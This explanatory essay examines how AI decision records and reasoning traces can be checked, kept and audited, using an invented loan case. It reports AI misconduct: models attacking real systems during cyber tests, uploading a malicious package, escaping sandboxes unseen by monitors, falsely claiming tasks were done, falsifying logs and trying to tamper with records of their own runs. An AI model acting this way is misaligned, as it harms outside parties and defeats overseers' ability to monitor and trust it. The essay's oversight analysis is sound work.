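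Only the arithmetic is repeatable, though. In the software that Akhtar and Freeman use, the agent that writes an argument also scores it, and they chose the scores in their main worked example by hand. An auditor could confirm that a career break scored 0.6 and tipped the decision, but could not tell from the record why it scored 0.6 and not 0.2. The employer can still record the CV as the model received it, the job criteria and what the human recruiter changed. To find out how the model treats career breaks, the employer would have to add and remove them across many CVs.

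## How can the decision record itself be checked?

A false entry in a decision record can look just like a true one. AI scribes, which write a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient, make such errors. *One note in three* (2026) compared notes from three scribes in current use with transcripts of the consultations. In one consultation, the clinician was arranging a heart tracing in case reception could find a slot, but the note recorded it as performed. In another, the patient recalled a blood-sugar result of about 7.7 per cent, but the note recorded a definite 7.0. A third note left out the patient's answer about allergies, although the clinician was prescribing a drug.

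A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was made, but it may still be false or incomplete. The note about the heart tracing was false and the one about the drug was incomplete, though both could have had integrity.

### What a hash chain protects

Organisations often protect a record's integrity with a hash chain, in which each entry's code is calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. A simplified rule might multiply the previous code by 4, add the amount in the new entry, and take the remainder after dividing by 97. Real codes are long enough that finding a different entry with the same code is impractical.

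Suppose the credit file in the loan example had shown debt payments of 1,700, or 42.5 per cent of income. The refusal would have been a mistake. Suppose also that someone at the lender later changed the entry to 1,900 to hide the mistake.

| Entry | Original amount | Original code | Amount after the edit | Code that now fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 4,000 | 23 | 4,000 | 23 |
| Debt payments | 1,700 | 46 | 1,900 | 52 |
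| Limit (per cent) | 43 | 33 | 43 | 57 |

The original debt entry gives 4 × 23 + 1,700 = 1,792, which leaves a remainder of 46. After the edit, the total is 1,992 and the remainder is 52, so anyone who repeats the calculation will see that the stored code of 46 no longer matches. Whoever made the edit could replace the stored codes too, but the last one would then be 57. An auditor who had received the original last code, 33, on the day of the decision would notice the difference.

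In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) randomly edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in chains of this kind 2,000 times. The software detected every change, as expected from the design of a hash chain. But Nakrani points out that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain, unless an outsider holds the last code. A chain also wouldn't have helped if the lender had entered 1,900 on the first day. The codes would have been 23, 52 and 57 from the start, and every check would have passed, as happened with the coding agent's falsified logs. A chain that had never included the debt entry would also pass.

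### Finding what is missing

A lender can't find missing entries by studying the ones it has. It needs a count from somewhere else, and Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple measure:

coverage = expected events with a validated entry / expected events

If the credit bureau billed the lender for 500 requests in March and the lender's log accounts for 490 of them, coverage is 0.98 and ten requests need explaining. The expected number has to come from outside the log. If the lender counted its own entries, coverage would always be 1, because a missing request would be missing from both counts. Even with an outside count, coverage measures only the events somebody knew to expect. If the underwriter phoned a branch manager about the applicant, the call wouldn't appear on the bureau's bill. Brömme's model is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether the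 measure helps auditors.

An individual entry can also be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that checked 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the content. For 74 of those, the software had stopped at exactly its 8,388,608-byte limit. A hash of a truncated file is valid, but it covers only the part the software read. A lender could likewise seal a credit file that is missing a debt at the end. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include whether the observation finished, which cases it was drawn from, and what was excluded and why.

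Zhao and colleagues show how records kept by separate systems can settle whether a claim is true. In their invented case, a firm states that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. They narrow the claim to emails with attachments sent in March, and require that a signed-in person approved the recipient and the exact attachment before each email was sent. The agent keeps its own log, a separate server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

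For one email, all three records agree. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval. If that server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim for the whole month. A third email can't be settled because the server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration.

If the loan record's statement that the underwriter opened the payslips rests on a ticked box in the lending software, it is no better evidence than the click in the chat window. A document store run by another department could record who opened which file and when, and a mailing company's count of refusal letters could be compared with the records to reveal any missing refusals. Brandes, summarising a proof by Zhao and colleagues, notes that a record written only by the organisation under audit can't establish that nothing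 is missing. The document store couldn't show whether the underwriter read the payslips carefully, and Zhao and colleagues accept that no record can show what an approver understood.

### Checking claims against facts the server holds

Software can catch some false statements before they lead to an action. In Zhu and Wang's design, the model's claims about a proposed action cover its purpose, the tool, the data affected, the policy rules relied on, the risk level and any untrusted documents involved. A server checks most of these claims against its own facts, such as the user's authorised request and the current policy. The claims can make the outcome stricter but never give the model more authority.

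For quantities, the rule is:

amount requested ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount authorised

Suppose the lender authorises the model to retrieve up to six payslips, and the model's output states that it will retrieve three. If it then requests three, the claim passes. If it requests 12, the server detects that the request contradicts the claim.

The server denies an action if any claim contradicts the facts. It sends the action to a person for review if something is uncertain or missing, or if the action is high-risk. It allows the action only if every check passes.

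Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios. Of these, 96 contained a contradiction, 32 called for review because of some doubt, and eight had claims that matched the facts. They also tried weaker versions of the check:

| What the server required | Contradictions allowed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Any written justification | 60 |
| Claims in the correct format | 55 |
| Claims that also match the action's main details | 35 |
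| The full comparison | 0 |

The perfect score mainly shows that the software follows its own specification, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the scenarios. They disclose their affiliation with the company behind the related software as a possible conflict of interest. The results for the weaker versions are more informative. The version that accepted any written justification stopped only contradictions involving high-risk actions, which the server would have sent for review anyway.

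Results with live models were more mixed. Four models wrote claims for 12 invented tasks, and the server reached the intended outcome in 71 of 96 first attempts. After the models received feedback, the figure fell to 66, because eight attempts got worse and only three improved. When the models had to repair claims with planted errors, the server reached the intended outcome in 19 of 32 attempts. Rechecking the saved claims with a later version of the software changed the three counts to 70, 65 and 17.

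The results behind the averages varied widely by model. Two models succeeded in all 24 of their first attempts. A smaller one, Nemotron 3 Nano, succeeded in only seven and often failed because its claims were malformed. The fourth failed eight attempts because of problems at its provider. The errors were at least on the safe side, since the server allowed none of the 64 attempts that it should have denied.

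A lender could use this method to confirm that its model requested the right applicant's file and applied the current policy. The lender couldn't confirm a claim that the applicant's overtime "looks irregular", because the server has no fact to compare with that judgement. The server's facts may also be wrong. If the credit bureau supplied the file of someone with the same name, every claim could match the server's facts even though the refusal was based on another person's debts.

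### Do these records help reviewers?

Three teams have tested whether better records make reviewing easier. Each team tested its own design, and none of the tests used human reviewers.

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes software that chooses among several options under an organisation's policies and records the options it considered, those it rejected and the reasons. Chernov compared these records with an ordinary log of one proposal and the verdict on it, using six questions an auditor might ask. An auditor could answer all six from the new records but only two from the log: whether the system had approved the request and why it had rejected a proposal. The log didn't show which option the system chose, what else it considered, whether an acceptable alternative existed or whether the decision could be re-derived.

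Chernov wrote the questions, and they weren't very demanding. The prototype answered every question even though it fully recorded only three of the seven items in its own specification. Chernov also re-derived all ten decisions from the records by picking the top-ranked option that had passed the policies. This shows that each choice followed from the recorded ranking and policy results, but not that the ranking and results were correct.

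The arrangement of the evidence may matter as much as the amount. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which AI agents develop stock-trading strategies. They asked a model acting as auditor to find particular pieces of evidence in 44 records of the system's work, with the same number of lookups each time.

| What the auditor received | Evidence found exactly | Decisions replayed |
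|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with links | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

A lender that saves everything in one unlabelled folder may therefore be unable to use the evidence it has. But the auditor had to return a file's exact location and matching hash, which favours an indexed system. Finding a file is also easier than noticing an error in it.

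A regulator might ask about decisions months later, for example asking in June whether the lender had refused anyone since January without requesting missing payslips. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had one model read an AI agent's work log and write a factual ledger of the agent's actions, without knowing which policies anyone would check later. A second model then checked the ledger against each new policy without seeing the log.

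Nagarajan and colleagues tested 900 logs from three existing collections against eight sets of policies. On four sets, models were significantly more accurate when they read the ledger than when they reread the full log. The difference was not significant on the other four. For the group with the longest logs, running eight separate checks with the ledger took about a fifth as many tokens as rereading the full logs, including the tokens used to write the ledger. The researchers had removed the agents' hidden reasoning from that group beforehand, so models could detect many breaches without it. They didn't test whether including it would have helped.

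The writing model recorded an action together with its recipient, amount or file only 30 per cent of the time when it filled in a ledger with fixed sections, against 71 per cent when it wrote a chronological account. In one case, it reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out the amount needed to check a spending limit. A lender can avoid losing amounts this way by having software copy them into the record instead of asking a model to summarise them.

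Ledger readers did worse when the evidence was in long documents. On tasks where an agent operated a computer, the ledger reader scored 0.770 and the full-log reader 0.896, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ledger readers also did worse on policies that depended on a message's content, and some ledgers did not record whether the user or the agent had taken an action. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the full logs and have a person review them before any decision with serious consequences.

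### Why reviewers need the sources

A further experiment, reported in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026), tested what happens when a judge has only the record. Singh asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to pick the better answer in each of 1,500 pairs for which people's preferences were already known. Some judges wrote down the relevant evidence while they could still see both answers. Others had to choose using only evidence that an earlier run of the same model had written down.

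| Agreement with people's preferences | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Answers and written evidence | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Written evidence only | 71.7% | 70.0% |

Writing down the evidence made almost no difference, but judges who saw only the written evidence did 4 to 6 percentage points worse than those who also saw the answers. They were also 8 to 10 points more likely to change their verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. Singh suggests that the written evidence left out distinctions the judges couldn't recover. The experiment can't confirm this, because it also split the work into two stages. The judges were models comparing answers by human preference, so the loss may be larger or smaller for people auditing loans.

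Together with the ledger results, this suggests that a reviewer should use the record to find the issue and the sources to settle it. A reviewer can redo the division from the loan record alone, but needs the payslips to judge whether the overtime was regular. In a hiring case, almost everything may depend on the CV. A lender or employer therefore has to keep the sources for as long as the record and let reviewers open them. This applies to Zhu and Wang's design too, because their ordinary evidence file contains hashes in place of documents, and a reviewer can't read a payslip from its hash.

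### Who should do the checking?

A lender might ask a second AI model to review its records, but that model may have the same blind spots as the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system under review, and who could have altered the evidence without detection. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If an internal team reviews a provider's logs with a model from the same family, the audit scores 1, 0 and 1, so its overall grade is 0.

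Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose the lender's model misses 10 per cent of faults, and 90 per cent of those misses come from weaknesses that its whole model family shares. A second model from that family would catch only about 9.9 per cent of the faults the first one missed. If the internal team reported 60 per cent of those, 5.9 per cent of the missed faults would be reported. These inputs are assumptions, and other values they tried gave results between 2.0 and 15.7 per cent. Some faults would stay hidden whatever the inputs, such as an operator's changes to the provider's logs.

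Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If n auditors make errors with a correlation of ρ, together they are worth:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, even a very large panel is worth no more than two independent opinions. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Using models from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence. A short program that divides debts by income would check the loan calculation better because it contains no language model, though it would still repeat any error in the credit file.

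The AI auditor's findings also need checking. Brömme recommends signing them with separately controlled keys, recording the auditor's model and prompt, and having people periodically compare a sample of them with the underlying records. But Brömme acknowledges that this may only shift the problem of trust from the auditor to whoever checks it.

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resist record-keeping imposed for accountability. They argue that such requirements change the work, because employees adapt to them and may try to evade them. In the loan case, a log of when the underwriter opened each payslip also monitors the underwriter. Someone with 60 files to finish might open every payslip for a second just so that the log shows they were opened. A written reason is even easier to supply without doing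 the work, because it usually has to come from the underwriter, while software can record the time automatically.

Someone outside the lending team can check the records by picking some at random and comparing them with the sources. If 2 per cent of the records were false, a sample of 100 would have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 0.2 per cent were false, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to find a common problem, but a single falsified refusal would probably go unnoticed unless the applicant complained.

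## When is keeping the reasoning in a separate store justified?

Live monitoring doesn't require keeping the trace, but people may need it later, for example to search old decisions for a newly discovered fault or to work out what went wrong in one of them. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues count investigating incidents as part of overseeing AI, alongside auditing models before deployment and monitoring them in use.

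### How much does reasoning add to a log of actions?

The most thorough comparison is Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI released in December 2025. They built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments and showed an AI monitor only a model's actions and final answer, only its reasoning, or everything.

Each score is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Some evaluations change one detail of the input and test whether the monitor can detect that detail's influence on the answer. In the invented postcode test, the model refused in 30 of 100 runs with the applicant's postcode and in 4 of 100 with another. The postcode caused at least 26 of the 30 refusals, so a good monitor should flag it in at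 least 26 of those traces. If it flags only 13, the share it catches is 13/26, or 0.5.

Monitors that saw only the reasoning did significantly better than those that saw only actions and answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning also tended to be easier to monitor. This is strong evidence that a lender with only an action log would miss things. However, Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favoured OpenAI's own models.

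Monitoring a model's reasoning works poorly in some cases that resemble the worries about lending. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports very low monitorability scores on a test of whether models change a moral judgement to agree with the user, which is similar to deferring to a branch manager's comment. In another test, where essential tools or information were missing, some models falsely implied that they had done the task, and their reasoning showed no sign of the lie. Guan and colleagues suggest that models probably don't need written reasoning to tell such a simple lie.

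They also argue that an unfaithful trace can still be useful if a monitor can predict the behaviour in question from it. That standard is fair for monitoring, where catching most bad cases is worthwhile, but a compliance record has to be accurate about the individual applicant.

One of their preliminary findings supports storing the reasoning. They asked models follow-up questions, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer, while the original prompt, reasoning and answer were still in the model's context. Monitors did better when they could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, and improved less when they saw only its reply. An investigator can use this technique months later only if someone has kept the original reasoning.

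### What investigators learned from Claude's reasoning

In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The investigators relied mainly on reading what the models did and the explanations in their reasoning.

They could do this only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed some incidents, including one from January that was found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. This wider search began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which an action log would usually also contain. The search is therefore better evidence for keeping logs in general than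 for keeping reasoning.

The reasoning was more valuable for telling similar-looking attacks apart. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. Based on this reasoning, the investigators replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead significantly less often.

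Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic. The model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have believed their surroundings were simulated. It later withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

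Investigators showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. The investigators also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45 per cent of the time. It gave up the original plan only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

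A monitor can make the same mistake as a human reader. Anthropic tested new monitors that review reasoning after the event. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's account of a simulation, but they caught the other incidents. New live monitors that can block actions reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Another model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the incident from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Someone who read only the original trace could wrongly conclude that the model stops when it learns it is doing harm.

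Investigators could not always tell whether a model understood that its actions were real. Tools that read Mythos 5's activations picked up signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its environment as simulated, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a separate case in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

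Still, Anthropic's investigators say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The Claude runs lasted 10 to 34 hours each, and the Mythos 5 transcript has nearly 1,900 actions. In a record that long, written reasoning is very useful as a guide to the model's apparent plans. A loan refusal may involve three tool calls, so there is much less for the trace to explain.

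### Accountability and access

*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) begins its legal argument for readable reasoning with incidents from the same summer, recounting how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face and how Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. It argues that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinise.

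The argument has some force in lending. A lender is responsible for an unlawful refusal even if nobody can explain the model's part in it. But if nobody can tell whether the cause was a badly written prompt, an instruction hidden in a payslip or a fault in the provider's model, it's hard to decide who should pay for the harm and what to fix. Readable reasoning can help identify the cause.

This is mainly a reason to build models that people can monitor, so a lender could fully accept it and still delete each trace after a few months.

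*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* calls more directly for access. It proposes giving businesses full traces, safety researchers enough data to test methods for interpreting models, and regulators "auditable decision processes". A regulator could audit most of a lender's process from decision records, model versions and test results, then ask for traces in selected cases. The essay also accepts that the evidence on whether traces are faithful is mixed.

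### A signal that is getting weaker

The value of a stored trace also depends on how much future models write down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

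凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. This increase casts doubt on the reassuring finding that long calculations mostly have to appear in the text. Reading a self-employed applicant's accounts is a different skill from competition mathematics, but a lender can no longer assume that its model needs to write the calculation down.

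AISI also tested whether models could escape a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, without alerting a monitor that had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

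Action logs alone are therefore becoming less adequate, which makes reasoning more worth keeping, but it is also becoming less dependable. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain-of-thought. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. A lender that builds a store for traces should expect to review every year whether the traces still help.

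### Privacy, disclosure and the duty to preserve

A reasoning trace can put personal data in places where nobody expects it. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) set up models as assistants for organisations such as a hospital, a tax office and a health insurer. Each model's instructions contained the records of three invented people and a rule to give each person only their own data. A logged-in user then asked for someone else's data, often indirectly. In one version, the user supplied a wrong social security number and asked the model to correct it.

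Depending on the model, 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Qwen3 8B disclosed data in 55 per cent of its answers when it didn't reason first and 42 per cent when it did, but with reasoning included, 65 per cent of its replies exposed data. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning didn't significantly reduce leaks that appeared only in the reasoning for any of them.

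The records were synthetic, the models were open-weight, and most of the requests were attempts to extract data. But one small model reproduced protected records in up to 32 per cent of its replies to questions that had nothing to do with personal data. A loan model that reads a joint bank statement might copy a former partner's debts into the applicant's trace. The lender already holds the statement, but it would then have a second copy of those debts in free text, where staff are less likely to look for them. If the applicant asked for the trace, the lender would have to find and remove the former partner's details before releasing it.

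In Europe, the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Keeping data in case it becomes useful is a poor purpose. The lender has a better one if it needs the data to investigate complaints and system failures, but it still has to justify how long it keeps the data.

Storing the traces also creates a legal risk for the lender. In American federal litigation, each side can demand unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Putting traces in a separate system or calling them unverified doesn't exempt them. A discrimination claim could centre on a stray line about defaults in the applicant's postcode, even if the postcode had no effect on the refusal.

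Once the lender expects a dispute, it can't solve this problem by deleting the trace. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a federal court held that a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must suspend its routine destruction of relevant documents. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can order measures to cure the harm when a party loses electronic evidence it should have preserved and can't replace it. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or even decide the case against that party.

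A preservation duty can also cover data from people who aren't involved in the dispute. In May 2025, a court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs that users had asked it to delete. The obligation lasted until September.

Most of this discussion concerns material that many deployers can't read. A lender that rents a hosted model can store the summary and any encrypted copy, but an investigator who needs the raw trace has to ask the provider. The lender should get a contract term requiring the provider to preserve a request's trace when the lender gives notice with the request number, and should find out how long the provider normally keeps traces.

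### A restricted store in practice

For the invented lender, moderate exclusion, with traces stored apart from the decision record and barred from training, might look like this:

| Part of the policy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Contents | The raw trace if the lender receives it, otherwise the summary and any encrypted copy, with the decision number, model version and a hash |
| Location | A separate system with its own encryption keys, which the lending model cannot edit |
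| Access | An investigator and a privacy officer must both approve, and software logs each opening |
| Period | Deletion after 90 days, except for a random 2 per cent of traces, which the lender keeps for two years |
| Release | After a complaint, a suspected failure, a regulator's request or a court order, the lender stops deletion and copies the relevant traces to a case file |
| Label | "Unverified model text. It may omit or misstate what decided this case." |
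| Training | The accounts that run training and grading have no permission to read the store |

An American lender would first need legal advice on whether Regulation B's 25-month retention rule covers traces. If it does, the 90-day limit is unlawful and the lender can apply only the other restrictions.

The decision record would contain the trace's hash and deletion date but none of its text. Readers would know that the trace exists and how long they have to request it. Release should never depend on the trace's contents, because a lender that could read traces before deciding which to release would tend to release those that supported its refusals to lend.

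The model is barred from editing the store because OpenAI found that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs, as 凤凰网科技 reports. METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in altering their reasoning. Staff shouldn't edit the originals either. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping an unaltered source record and separate derived copies, because nobody can restore material removed from the source. The lender could remove names from a copy for the engineers and leave the original sealed until its deletion date.

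Blocking training accounts from the store is a better safeguard than a written rule against training on the reasoning, because the companies that accidentally graded reasoning had intended to avoid it. The lender can test the block by trying to open the store from a training account. It can also plant a dummy trace containing a unique string in the store and search its training data for that string. If the string turns up, the block has failed, although its absence doesn't prove that the block works.

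### A contested loan refusal

Suppose the applicant the lender refused on 12 March complains on 2 April that the real reason was their address. The trace is due for deletion on 10 June, so the lender suspends deletion and copies the trace to the case file.

A different underwriter should decide the appeal from the payslips, credit file and lending policy before opening the trace, because fluent reasoning can bias a reader towards the model's conclusion. Debt payments are still 47.5 per cent of income, so the refusal stands unless the applicant sends the missing payslips or corrects a figure. The lender then reruns the application with other postcodes, and does the same for versions with lower debts. It would do this whatever the trace contained, because the complaint had already raised the postcode as a possible influence.

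The trace would be more useful if it contained something nobody had thought to ask about. Suppose it includes a remark that the fonts on two payslips don't match and that the applicant may have forged them. Neither the refusal letter nor the decision record mentions forgery. With the trace, the applicant can explain that the employer changed payroll software in January, and the lender can rerun the case with clean copies of the payslips. If borderline versions of the application are then refused less often, the lender has found a fault that affects applicants whose employers changed software.

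A trace that mentions only income and debts would not help the lender's defence. The label is mainly for cases where a manager is tempted to send such a trace to the applicant as proof that the address played no part in the decision.

### A suspected system failure

Suppose instead that on 20 March the lender notices that its model misread some income figures in January. The store still holds every trace since 20 December. The decision records contain the figure the model used and the payslip it came from, so staff can find the affected applicants by comparing the two. They should compare them in every case, because a search of the traces would miss cases where the model made the error without writing it down.

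The traces might show how the error arose. If many of them contain a step that treats take-home pay as gross pay, the engineers have a likely cause to test, and they may find it in an afternoon instead of a week. They would confirm it by correcting the instruction and rerunning the January files.

The 90-day period would be too short if the lender didn't discover the January problem until August, as happened with Anthropic's January incident. The random sample is for cases like this. A lender that decides 40,000 applications a year would have about 67 sampled traces from January. If the fault was visible in 5 per cent of that month's traces, the sample would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it was visible in 1 per cent, the chance would be about even. Keeping every trace for two years would remove that uncertainty, but the lender would hold about seven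 times as many traces at any one time.

Keeping complete traces for a year may be reasonable if the lender gives the model more freedom. A model that contacts employers, requests documents and negotiates repayments over several days creates a long history of choices, including options it rejected.

### Does routine deletion destroy evidence the applicant needs?

The lender knows that a trace exists and when it will be deleted, but the applicant normally doesn't. A short retention period is also convenient for the lender, because most embarrassing traces will be deleted before anyone complains. The preservation rules don't fully correct this, since they generally apply only once a dispute is foreseeable.

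Telling people about the trace would remove part of the imbalance, because they are unlikely to ask a lender to keep a record they have never heard of. The refusal letter could state that the lender holds the model's reasoning until 10 June and will keep it longer on request. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person can already require an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if that person needs the data for a legal claim.

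People who discover a problem late are harder to protect. An applicant in the United States generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a pattern of discrimination may take years to emerge. Tests across thousands of applications are better evidence of such a pattern than individual traces. The lender can run these tests long after the traces are gone if it has kept the inputs and can still use the same model.

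Often it can't, because the provider has withdrawn that version. Surviving traces might then be the only direct evidence of how the model read applications, and deleting them would do real damage. The lender can limit this by saving the results of its earlier tests and keeping the sample from that version until the deadline for claims has passed. Those records would help to show a pattern, but they wouldn't help the applicant with the mismatched payslips who complained in the fourth month, because the only mention of forgery would probably have been deleted.
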